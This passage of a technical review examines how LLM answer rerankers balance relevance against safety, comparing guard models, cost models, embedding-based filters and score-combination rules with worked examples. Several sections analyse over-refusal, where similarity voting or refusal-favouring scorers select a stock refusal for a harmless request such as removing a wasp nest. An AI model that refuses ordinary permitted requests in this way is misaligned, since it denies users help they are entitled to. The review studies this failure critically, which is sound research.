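Jinnai and colleagues checked this on real pools by measuring how far each candidate lay from the centre of the pool's embeddings. That distance correlated with average similarity at about −0.57 to −0.86, so central candidates did score higher, as expected when both quantities come from the same embeddings. A candidate's probability under the base model was almost unrelated to its distance from the centre, with correlations of 0.10 or less. A variant of the method that penalized improbable candidates instead of dissimilar ones improved only marginally on best-of-N.

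For the main experiment, they sampled up to 128 answers per prompt from Mistral 7B, a small open model. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and from two subsets of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The Helpfulness subset contains mostly ordinary requests, and the Harmlessness subset contains many attempts to get harmful replies. They used one reward model to choose among the answers and Eurus to evaluate the choices. Generating the 128 answers took 134 seconds, and computing the similarities took 2 seconds.

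They chose β separately for each dataset and reward model, using 1,000 other prompts, but later found that ten were enough to get close to the best value. For a reward model called SHP-Large, the best β was 0.05 on Helpfulness, 0.5 on AlpacaFarm and 2 on Harmlessness. The best weight for agreement was therefore 40 times as high on the harmlessness prompts as on the helpfulness ones. A public chatbot receives both kinds, so one fixed β would suit at most one of them. For another reward model, OASST, the best β on all three datasets was 20, the highest value they tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

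### How much agreement helps

Jinnai and colleagues report that MBR-BoN did better than both best-of-N and MBR in most settings. The follow-up by Ichihara and colleagues gives the size of the gains. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Eurus scored MBR-BoN's choice above best-of-N's, with ties counting as half a win. The last column shows each reward model's rank correlation with Eurus on the Harmlessness prompts.

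| Reward model | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Correlation with Eurus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 50.2 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 0.09 |
| SHP-XL | 49.0 | 50.1 | 57.1 | 0.14 |
| OASST | 50.6 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 0.37 |
| PairRM | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.36 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 0.60 |

With about 1,000 prompts per dataset, chance could move a result up to about three points from 50. Only two of the fifteen results are clearly above that range, and both come from reward models whose rankings on the Harmlessness prompts had little in common with those of Eurus. With the strongest reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, agreement made no difference on any dataset.

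The largest gain was also measured against a very weak baseline. On the Harmlessness prompts, a randomly picked answer beat best-of-N with SHP-Large 52.7% of the time, and MBR alone beat it 57.4% of the time. A plausible explanation is that SHP-Large scores answers on helpfulness, and on these prompts the most helpful answer is often the harmful one. If so, MBR-BoN gained partly by relying less on a misleading score.

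Agreement alone is a weak measure of relevance, but it is better than choosing at random. On AlpacaFarm, MBR won 36.0% of comparisons against best-of-N with OASST, while a random choice won 20.5%. MBR won only 13.0% against best-of-N with RM-Mistral-7B, so replacing a good reward model with similarity would make the selected answers much worse.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule that ignores meaning and penalizes short answers, by subtracting β divided by the answer's length in tokens from the reward. With β at 20, a 50-token answer loses 0.4 and a 200-token answer loses 0.1. This rule roughly matched MBR-BoN on AlpacaFarm and Helpfulness, so the small gains there may have little to do with semantic agreement. On Harmlessness with SHP-Large, its win rate was 54.8%, compared with 62.2% for MBR-BoN, so semantic agreement did seem to help there.

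The follow-up also gives a theoretical reason why agreement might protect against a faulty reward model. It proves that a related method, which chooses among candidates at random with set probabilities, maximizes the worst-case reward over a certain range of reward-model errors. The proof assumes that the model's errors on two answers differ by no more than the distance between their embeddings. Negation can break this assumption. If a reward model is insensitive to the word "never", it may score one sentence correctly and its opposite very wrongly, although their embeddings are nearly the same. Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether real errors meet the condition. In their comparisons with best-of-N, the randomized method won between 49.5% and 51.2% of the time.

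Both studies used a reward model as the judge, and Eurus scores general preference rather than harm. The results on the Harmlessness prompts therefore don't measure how many of the selected answers were harmful.

### When the pool agrees on something harmful

Agreement identifies what the base model usually writes, which may be unsafe. Suppose a share h of the pool is harmful and the rest is safe. Let s be the average cosine within each group and t the lower average cosine between the groups. A harmful candidate then has an average similarity of hs + (1 − h)t, and a safe one has (1 − h)s + ht. The harmful candidate's lead is:

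(2h − 1)(s − t)

This is positive whenever more than half the pool is harmful. If two of the three egg answers had recommended a month, MBR would probably have returned one of them. In MBR-BoN, a larger β would strengthen the effect.

The groups may also differ in how closely their members resemble one another. Refusals often use stock phrases, so MBR can select one even when refusals are in the minority. Suppose four of ten candidates are refusals with an average cosine of 0.95 among themselves, six are useful answers with an average of 0.6, and the average between the groups is 0.3. A refusal then has an average similarity of 0.56 and a useful answer 0.48, so MBR returns a refusal. That may be the best result for a harmful request, but it would be over-refusal for the request about the wasps' nest.

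When a base model gives harmful answers more often than safe ones, generating more candidates makes a safe majority less likely. If 60% of its answers are harmful, a pool of five candidates has a safe majority in about 32% of cases, and a pool of 101 has one in about 2%.

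## Scoring candidates for safety

When most candidates are harmful, ranking them by how well they agree with each other favours a harmful one, so a reranking system needs a scorer that estimates harm directly. Such scorers differ in their inputs, their training examples and what their scores mean.

### Why the scorer needs the prompt

A scorer that takes only the answer as input will give the candidate "Yes, twice a day" the same safety score whether the user asked about brushing a puppy's teeth or about swallowing eight paracetamol tablets at a time. The answer is harmless in the first case and dangerous in the second.

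Toxicity classifiers such as Perspective and Detoxify are limited to rating one text at a time. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns separate scores for toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and four other qualities. Developers built such tools to moderate the comments people post online, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that text from language models differs from those comments.

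A toxicity classifier, like a list of banned words, is better suited to rewriting insults than to checking answers, because dangerous advice can be polite. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, using question-answer pairs that people and an AI system had jointly labelled as safe or unsafe.

| Scorer | Unsafe pairs caught | Safe pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
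| Perspective | 11% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 59% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 10.7% |
| Classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | 94% | 7.7% |

Judging from the figures, about half the pairs were unsafe, so a scorer that labeled every pair safe would have been right about half the time. Perspective was right 53% of the time. The last classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the same dataset, and the first two might have caught more with a lower threshold. But the gap between the toxicity tools and Llama Guard 2 is too wide for either explanation to cover fully.

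### Guard models

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. To classify an answer, Llama Guard takes a list of harm categories, the prompt and the answer as input, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. Llama Guard 3 covers 14 categories, including violent crime, privacy, self-harm and elections.

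A reranker needs a number instead of a word. It can take the raw scores, z, that the guard model gave to the two possible words and convert them into a probability:

P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

The safety score is 1 minus the probability of "unsafe". If the raw score for "safe" is 2 points higher than the one for "unsafe", the safety score is 0.88. If it is 5 points higher, the safety score is 0.993.

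Because the categories are part of the input, a developer can rewrite them without retraining the model. This helps because an answer that suits a creative writing assistant may break a bank's rules. However, *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing safety classifiers often fail to apply new rules correctly.

### Separate labels for harm and helpfulness

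A cost model also learns from human labels, but it learns to compare harmful answers as well as detect them. One source of these labels is *BeaverTails*, by Ji, Liu and colleagues, in which annotators worked in two stages. First, they checked each question and answer together against 14 harm categories, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked several answers to the same question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. A complete recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness.

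The project's annotators initially judged safety and ranked the answers in a single stage. They disagreed with the researchers so often about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question that a large part of the rankings was unusable. Splitting the task raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether annotators agree more when they label helpfulness and safety separately than when they give one overall preference. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. This may be because an overall preference also depends on how each person weighs harm against helpfulness.

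Their cost model assigns each answer a number, C, and learns from two kinds of label at once:

P(A is more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B)))

P(A is unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−C(A))

The first formula is the one reward models use, with harm in place of preference. It doesn't fix the zero point of the scale, so the second formula sets zero where an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An answer with a cost above zero is probably unsafe, and a cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of being unsafe. A reranker can use the negative of the cost as its safety score and zero as a natural threshold.

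For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues used human judgement to check whether a cost of zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones. They asked people to grade the safety of answers, and counted grades of 3 or lower as unsafe. The cost fell as the grade rose, and it crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, the boundary between unsafe and safe.

### A language model as judge

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to rate each candidate, given the prompt and a written description of what counts as harmful. The model needs no special training, and the instructions define what its scores mean.

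In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 in this way to label answers for a benchmark of reward models. For each prompt, GPT-4 first listed five features that a good answer should have, then rated each answer on a five-point scale. This method can account for more than whether an answer refuses or complies. For example, a request for help with a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while someone who writes about harming themselves also needs a humane reply. In a sample of harmlessness comparisons, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's ratings 78% of the time.

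Zhou and colleagues found that some judges gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because their own safety policies interfered with the task. A neutral verdict on two dangerous answers doesn't help in avoiding the worse one.

### Reading the base model's internal states

All the scorers so far read finished text. While a language model processes a text, it also computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and these may contain information about harm that is hard to detect from the words. Du, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, built a ranker that uses them. It works as follows:

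1. The base model processes the prompt and each candidate. For each text, the system takes the hidden state at the last token, from roughly the lowest quarter of the model's layers.
2. A small network shortens these lists, which typically contain 4,096 numbers each, and passes them together through a single transformer layer. This layer adjusts each list in the light of the others.
3. The safety score of a candidate is the cosine between its adjusted list and the prompt's.

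The base model stays unchanged, and the ranker has fewer than 5 million parameters, compared with about 7 billion in the base models. Training converts the scores for one prompt into probabilities that add up to 1, and pushes them towards equal values for the safe candidates and 0 for the unsafe ones. If two of four candidates are safe, the target is 0.5 for each of those two. The cosine therefore comes to measure how safe a candidate appears for this prompt compared with the rest of its pool. Adding another candidate can change every candidate's score, so a fixed safety threshold would be hard to set. The method also needs access to the hidden states, which rules out models available only through another company's interface.

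The first results column below gives the share of test pairs in which the ranker chose the safe answer over the harmful one. The other two columns come from a more realistic test, in which the ranker chose among answers the base model had generated. They compare the ranker's choice with the answer to which the base model assigned the highest probability.

| Benchmark | Prepared pairs | Base model's choice | Ranker's choice |
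|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88.1% | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| SorryBench | 87.9% | 65.3% | 76.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 90.3% | 24.6% | 39.0% |

The first column averages results over three base models, and the others over two. The ranker helped in the realistic test, but much less than its accuracy on prepared pairs would suggest. For one base model, Qwen, the HarmBench result rose only from 82.5% to 83.2%. Some of the real candidate pools may have contained no safe answer.

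The prepared pairs were also unusually easy. Du and colleagues prompted the models to produce both safe and harmful answers, then kept only safe answers containing words such as "sorry" or "unable" and harmful ones containing words such as "sure" or "certainly". A ranker could do well on these pairs just by recognizing refusals. The baseline, a reward model based on GPT-2, was also weak. It chose correctly between 45% and 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

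Rankers trained on one benchmark and tested on another had an average accuracy between 77% and 86%. On questions about social bias, accuracy was 52.5%, barely better than guessing. Reranking ten answers to each mathematics problem left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, at 68.5% to 69.1% compared with 68.7% without reranking. But candidate solutions to a mathematics problem hardly differ in safety, so harmless questions about sensitive subjects would better test whether reranking makes answers less helpful.

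### Similarity to forbidden ideas

In the method that Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) describe in *DIESEL*, semantic similarity is itself the safety score. The developer lists forbidden ideas in ordinary language, such as "violence and violent crimes", and an embedding model compares the text y with each idea r:

safety(y) = 1 − max cos(y, r), over all forbidden ideas r

The formula uses only the closest idea, so one strong match lowers the score no matter how many unrelated ideas are on the list. Anyone can add a new idea by writing a phrase, without retraining.

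DIESEL applies this score while the base model is writing. At each step, it takes the five most probable next tokens, adds each one to the answer so far, and scores the five results for safety. It then chooses the token with the highest value of:

P(token) + α · d · safety

Here α is 15, and d is the difference between the highest and lowest of the five safety scores. If d is 0.1, the safest token gains 0.15 on the least safe one, which can reverse a moderate lead in probability. If d is 0.02, the gain is only 0.006, and the base model's probabilities usually determine which token is chosen. When all five safety scores are below 0.6, DIESEL stops and returns a refusal.

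Ganon and colleagues tested the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Under the strongest attack on Llama 3, the share of unsafe answers fell from 93% to 22%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. For Vicuna, an older chat model, it fell from 91% to 35%. Accuracy on three benchmarks of ordinary questions changed by no more than two percentage points, and generation took 1.3 to 2 times as long.

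A reranker could apply the same safety formula to finished answers, using one embedding per candidate. The list of forbidden ideas would stay the same, and the cut-off would become a safety threshold, with the reranker abstaining when no candidate passes. Scoring whole answers would avoid one weakness of DIESEL, which cannot take back a token that later tokens make unsafe. DIESEL's measured results would not carry over, because they come from steering every word. One dangerous sentence among several harmless paragraphs might also go undetected, because a single embedding represents the whole answer.

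DIESEL would still be unable to tell the two meanings of "Yes, twice a day" apart, because it compares only the answer with the list. Embeddings also capture mostly topic, so a leaflet on escaping domestic violence could be closer to "violence and violent crimes" than a veiled threat. Ganon and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles with vaguer harms such as misinformation, which often takes fact-checking to detect.

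### What a safety score of 0.9 means

A safety threshold of 0.9 is only meaningful if scores near 0.9 can be taken at face value. A scorer is calibrated if, of all the answers it rates as 90% likely to be safe, about 90% really are safe. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. It sorts a scorer's predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

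ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m and n is the total. If a scorer averages 95% confidence on a group of 100 answers and is right on 75 of them, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues measured this for nine guard models from 2024 or earlier. When the models classified answers, the average error ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one of the HarmBench classifiers. Llama Guard 3 had an average error of 24.0%. An error above 10% usually counts as poor. The guard models tended to be overconfident. On one set of prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence between 90% and 100%.

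The error also depended on which model wrote the answers. Llama Guard 3's error was 17.1% on answers from Qwen and 36.5% on answers from Koala. A developer who replaces the base model may therefore need to set the threshold again, even if the guard model stays the same.

One common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the guard model's raw scores by a constant, so that an overconfident 0.99 might become 0.85. Liu and colleagues found it useful for classifying answers. It makes thresholds more reliable, but it cannot improve a ranking based on safety alone, because it leaves the candidates in the same order.

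### Ordering the candidates for one prompt

A scorer can be accurate and perfectly calibrated but still useless for choosing between candidates. For example, a test might have 100 prompts with ten answers each. Fifty prompts are harmless, and so are all their answers. The other fifty are dangerous, and each has nine unsafe answers and one safe one. A scorer that used only the prompt could rate every answer to a harmless prompt as 0% likely to be unsafe, and every answer to a dangerous prompt as 90% likely. It would classify 95% of the answers correctly, and its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. But it would give all ten candidates for a dangerous prompt the same score, so the choice between them would be random and would find the safe answer only one time in ten.

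A scorer can be better at classifying answers as safe or unsafe than at ranking them by harm. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on all their data classified 85.8% of answers correctly, but it identified the more harmful of two answers to the same prompt only 70.4% of the time. Comparing is harder because both answers may be safe or both unsafe. The comparison labels are also less certain. Annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of safety comparisons, so some of the model's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

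The severity of harm is also hard to judge. The PKU-SafeRLHF classifier in the first table, which also sorts unsafe answers into three levels of severity, correctly identified 85% of the moderate cases but only 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that guard models give little information about severity because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Such scores can still rank candidates, since 0.999 is higher than 0.998, but a difference that small has little effect when a system adds the safety score to a relevance score.

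One kind of reward model reads the safety rules along with the conversation. Part of its training uses pairs of rules, one stricter than the other. For example, a strict rule might forbid all violent content, and a lenient one only the worst of it. An answer that breaks the lenient rule is a more serious violation than one that breaks only the strict rule, so the model can learn a scale of severity without new human labels. The model was designed mainly for training other models, so anyone using it for reranking would have to test separately whether its scores order real candidates well.

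The RMB benchmark directly tests how well a scorer ranks answers. In the simpler test, the scorer must pick the better of two answers. In the harder test, it gets one good answer and at least two worse ones, and passes only if it prefers the good answer to each of the others. The table shows results on harmlessness.

| Scorer | Type | Better of two | Best of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Judge | 81.4% | 68.2% |
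| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge | 66.1% | 29.9% |

Some decline in accuracy from pairs to lists is inevitable. A scorer that ranks the better answer first in 80% of pairs would rank it above two other answers only 64% of the time if its errors were independent. But the size of the decline varies by scorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Skywork model were almost equally accurate on pairs, but the Skywork model was much more accurate on lists. Because a reranker has to choose from a list, a developer who chose a scorer by its accuracy on pairs could miss an important difference.

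All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may score much higher. GPT-4 also supplied the ratings treated as correct, which may have favoured the closely related GPT-4o. *Reward Auditor* (2025) later tested reward models on altered inputs and found high risks in nearly all of them on safety questions. The weaknesses were much more visible on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench, so a scorer's apparent safety depends partly on the benchmark.

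Zhou and colleagues also compared how the ten best scorers ranked on helpfulness and on harmlessness. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.57, so scorers that judged one quality better tended to judge the other worse. Ten scorers are too few to establish a general rule, but the result supports using separate scorers for relevance and safety.

### Systematic errors

Some errors affect particular people or subjects more than others. Toxicity classifiers learn from online comments, where words such as "gay" or "Muslim" often appear in abuse, so a classifier can come to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Similarly, if annotators mistake ordinary African American English for rudeness, the classifier learns their mistake. In a reranker, such errors can change the advice people receive. When a gay teenager asks about sexual health, a frank answer that uses the word "gay" could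 rank below a vague one that avoids it.

Accuracy also varies with the type of harm. In RMB, every scorer was weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sex-related topics, some scorers were right more than 70% of the time, while others did worse than chance. Ji and colleagues warn that PKU-SafeRLHF needs more labels from specialists to cover the risks of legal, medical and financial advice.

Much of the evidence is limited to English. RMB uses only English prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF has limited coverage of other languages. Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL on prompts in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish, and the share of unsafe answers fell in all six. In some cases an English list of forbidden ideas worked as well as or better than a list in the prompt's language, which they attribute to the embedding model being trained on more English text. However, they again used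 Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers, so the measured improvement depends on how well it detects harm in those languages.

Two safety scorers can also rate the same answer differently. Wachi and colleagues filtered candidates with Llama Guard 3 and then checked the selected answers with HarmBench's classifier, which labelled some of them unsafe. Many scorers also favour refusals, which are easy to recognize as safe.

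## Combining relevance and safety into one choice

Developers have used several rules for turning a relevance score and a safety score into one choice, for instance in the chatbots LaMDA and Sparrow and the text-detoxification systems SmurfCat and HSPD. Different rules can return very different answers from the same pool. Suppose a user asks, "How do I get rid of a wasp nest in my wall?", and the base model generates five candidates with these invented scores:

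| Candidate | Content | Relevance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full instructions, starting with "seal the hole" | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| B | Full instructions with precautions | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| C | How to find the nest and keep away from it, but not how to treat it | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| D | Advice to call a pest controller | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| E | A refusal | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Sealing the hole is hazardous because the trapped wasps can chew through plasterboard and come out inside the house.

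Each candidate in the table is safer but less relevant than the one above it, so none beats another on both scores. Economists call such options Pareto-optimal, meaning that switching from one to another always lowers one of the scores. If a pool contains a candidate that is best on both, any sensible rule will return it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports such a case from a search for better agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. On one benchmark, the last round of the search produced a harness that was best on both objectives.

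### Adding the two scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) · relevance + w · safety

The developer chooses w, the weight on safety, between 0 and 1. At 0.5, B scores highest with 0.80, followed by C with 0.76 and D with 0.75. A is 0.10 more relevant than B but 0.35 less safe, so the two tie when 0.10(1 − w) equals 0.35w, at a weight of about 0.22. A scores highest below that weight, B from there up to 0.625, D from 0.625 to 0.816, and E above 0.816. A cautious developer who set w to 0.9 would therefore select E, the refusal to discuss wasps.

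No weight makes C the top choice, because it beats B only when w is above 0.68 and beats D only when w is below 0.56. On a graph of safety against relevance, the straight line from B to D passes through a safety of 0.84 at C's relevance of 0.70. C, at 0.82, lies just below that line. A weighted sum can only pick points on the outer edge of the plotted set, and C is slightly inside it. If C's safety were 0.85, it would win for weights between 0.60 and 0.67.

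This is a general limit of weighted sums. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that they find only solutions on the convex part of the Pareto front, which is the set of all Pareto-optimal options. *ParetoHqD* (2025) raises the same objection for language models that must satisfy several aims. If the front curves inwards along its whole length, a weighted sum can select only its two endpoints.

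Losing C doesn't matter to a developer who cares only about average scores. A system that returned B 40% of the time and D 60% of the time would average 0.70 for relevance and 0.84 for safety, which is better than C. But each user sees one answer, and if that answer must score at least 0.80 for safety, C is the most relevant one available.

The Tchebycheff rule can select candidates like C. It measures how far each candidate falls short of an ideal score on relevance and safety, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and returns the candidate whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 1 on both scores and the weights are 0.4 for relevance and 0.6 for safety, C falls short by 0.30 on relevance and 0.18 on safety. Weighting reduces these to 0.12 and 0.108, so C's larger weighted shortfall is 0.12, compared with 0.15 for B and 0.16 for D. The rule therefore returns C.

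### Putting the scores on one scale

A weight means little unless both scores use the same scale. If relevance were scored out of 10, A would get 9.5 and B 8.5. Adding the safety scores with equal weight would give A 9.9 and B 9.25, and the user would get the hazardous answer. This is equivalent to a safety weight of only 0.09 on the original scales. Reward models make the problem worse because their scores have no fixed range or zero point.

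One remedy is to rescale each score within the pool, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. The result can then depend on a candidate that has no chance of winning. With rescaled scores and a safety weight of 0.6, D wins the wasp pool. If the base model had not generated the refusal, relevance would range over 0.35 points instead of 0.75. Each difference in relevance would then count for more than twice as much, and B would win. Calculating the scaling once from many prompts and keeping it fixed is more stable.

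### Multiplying the scores

A system can also multiply the two scores. B wins again with 0.64, followed by C with 0.57, D with 0.54, A with 0.38 and E with 0.20. A candidate that is very weak on either score gets a low product, so A and E fall well behind.

The product also has a natural meaning. Suppose each score is a calibrated probability that a person would judge the answer relevant, or safe, and that the two judgements are independent. The product is then the probability that the answer is both. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a version of this rule for reward models, whose raw scores are not probabilities. It works as follows:

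1. Choose a reference level for each quality. For harmlessness they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and estimated the reward that only the best 15% would exceed.
2. Subtract the reference from the candidate's reward, and convert the difference into the probability that a person would prefer the candidate to the reference.
3. Add the logarithms of the two probabilities, which ranks candidates in the same order as multiplying the probabilities.

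Subtracting the reference answer's reward supplies the missing zero point. In one of the paper's examples, people would prefer one answer to the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, and another answer 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The raw rewards add up to about 4.4 for both answers, because the second answer's very high score makes up for its poor one. Multiplying the two probabilities for each answer instead gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the answer that does well on both qualities ranks clearly higher.

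Wang and colleagues used this score to train a small language model, which became more helpful and more harmless than one trained on the sum of the raw rewards. They did not test the score for reranking, but the arithmetic of the example applies there too. The conversion matters to a reranker only when the system combines two scores, because with a single reward model it leaves the candidates in the same order. The assumption of independence is doubtful if people who dislike a harmful answer also tend to mark it as unhelpful.

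Multiplying relevance by safety can favor a harmful answer over a refusal when the relevance scorer rates the refusal close to zero. Suppose the pool for a dangerous request contains a harmful answer with relevance 0.95 and safety 0.05, and a refusal with relevance 0.20 and safety 0.99. The products are about 0.05 and 0.20, so the refusal is chosen. If the refusal's relevance were 0.02 instead, its product would fall to about 0.02, and the harmful answer would be chosen.

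### Requiring a minimum safety score

One way to combine the two scores is to return the most relevant candidate that passes a safety threshold. In the wasp pool, a threshold of 0.70 returns B, 0.80 returns C, 0.85 returns D and 0.95 returns E. Above 0.99, no candidate passes and the system abstains. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues for this approach, which it calls "satisficing alignment". It holds that maximizing one main objective, such as helpfulness, is often enough as long as others, such as harmlessness, stay within acceptable limits.

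The advantage of this rule is that relevance cannot make up for danger. With a threshold of 0.70, A is rejected no matter how helpful it is, whereas in a weighted sum a high enough relevance score can outweigh almost any safety score. The drawback is an abrupt cut-off. Moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.76 replaces B with C, so the user no longer learns how to treat the nest, although a difference of 0.01 is probably smaller than the scorer's error. The rule also ignores differences in safety above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, a candidate scoring 0.86 for relevance and 0.70 for safety would beat B. Wachi and colleagues also show that this rule can fail more often as N grows.

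A threshold also depends on the absolute level of the safety scores. If a cost model rates every answer too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the candidates correctly, but a threshold can reject safe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the cost model from Safe RLHF on 1,000 examples from that project's own test data. The model labelled all 534 unsafe answers as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A reranker with its threshold at zero, the natural boundary on that cost scale, would have rejected about nine in ten of the safe answers. These counts imply 58% accuracy, far below what Dai and colleagues reported for their cost model, so the result may partly reflect how Pandit and colleagues set up the test.

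### Letting one score decide at a time

A conditional rule uses the safety score in some cases and the relevance score in the others. Meta used one to train its chat models, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. One reward model scored each answer for safety (R_s) and another for helpfulness (R_h), and the rule combined them:

R = R_s, if the prompt has a risk tag or R_s < 0.15

R = R_h, otherwise

Meta had tagged the prompts that might provoke unsafe answers. On the company's safety test set, 89% of the answers flagged by the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe (its precision), but it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers (its recall). The tags presumably make up for some of those misses, since answers to tagged prompts are always chosen by safety score.

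Meta also converted the combined scores to an unbounded scale and standardized them to keep training stable. A reranker could skip both steps because neither changes the order of the candidates.

In the wasp pool, the rule can only choose A, the most helpful answer, or E, the safest. All five safety scores are above 0.15, so it chooses A unless the prompt is tagged, in which case it chooses E. A live system would also need a classifier to tag new prompts, and one mistake by that classifier would give the user a hazardous answer instead of a refusal, or the reverse.

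The rule can also misrank candidates, because it can compare one candidate's safety score with another's helpfulness score. Suppose an untagged prompt produces an unsafe answer, which the rule ranks by its safety score of 0.14, and a refusal, which it ranks by its helpfulness score of 0.10. The rule then picks the unsafe answer. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the combinations of two reward models in Llama 2 and Sparrow as heuristic and argue for an explicit limit on harm instead.

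### Deriving the weight from a harm budget

A weighted sum leaves the developer to guess the weight. LARA, the method that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces, calculates it from a budget for average harm. The reranker returns the candidate with the highest value of:

r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

Here r is the reward, c is the cost from a cost model, and λ is the weight on cost. If cost is 1 minus the safety score, this is equivalent to the weighted sum with w = λ/(1 + λ). In the wasp pool, A would be chosen for λ below 0.29, B between 0.29 and 1.67, D between 1.67 and 4.44, and E above 4.44.

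The method starts from a constrained problem. It looks for the way of answering that gives the highest average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the base model, while keeping average cost at or below a budget τ. For any fixed λ, the best solution is to multiply the base model's probability of each answer by e^((r − λc)/β), where β sets how strongly the method holds to the base model, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. That leaves only λ to find:

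1. Generate 20 answers to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and score every answer for reward and cost.
2. Try a value of λ. Weight the answers to each prompt by e^((r − λc)/β) and calculate the weighted average cost over all the prompts.
3. If the average is above the budget, try a higher λ. If it is below, try a lower one.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

This is a binary search, and it works because the average cost never rises as λ increases. The search is fast because it needs no further text from the model. LARA repeats it on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration prompts, which took about two minutes, and uses the 97.5th percentile of the results as a cautious estimate of λ. The reranker should generate at least as many candidates as the calibration did, because with a smaller pool the calculated λ would be too high.

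The table shows how λ changed with the budget for Llama-3.2-3B when the reranker chose among 20 candidates.

| Budget for average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | n/a |

With no penalty, the selected answers had an average cost of −3.50. Lowering the average further requires a steeply increasing penalty weight λ, which grows tenfold between budgets of −4.25 and −4.50. No λ can meet a budget of −5.00, because the base model does not write enough low-cost answers. This cost model learned only from comparisons, so a developer cannot tell from a budget of −4 how many answers will be harmful.

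*Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026), which steers an unchanged model by choosing among prompts, similarly links limits to weights. It treats a minimum for expected safety as a weighted sum with an implicit weight, so raising the minimum is equivalent to raising the weight. This equivalence holds for averages over many choices but can fail for a single pool. In the wasp pool, a minimum of 0.80 returns C, but no weight does.

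### What LARA achieved

The main tests used two small base models, Llama-3.2-3B with a budget of −4 and Qwen-2.5-3B with a budget of 0.8. On test prompts from BeaverTails, values of λ below the calculated one broke the budget, while higher values met it but gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. The same pattern appeared with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The calibration therefore carried over to new prompts from the same dataset. But these averages come from the same scorers used to choose the answers, so they don't establish that the answers were harmless.

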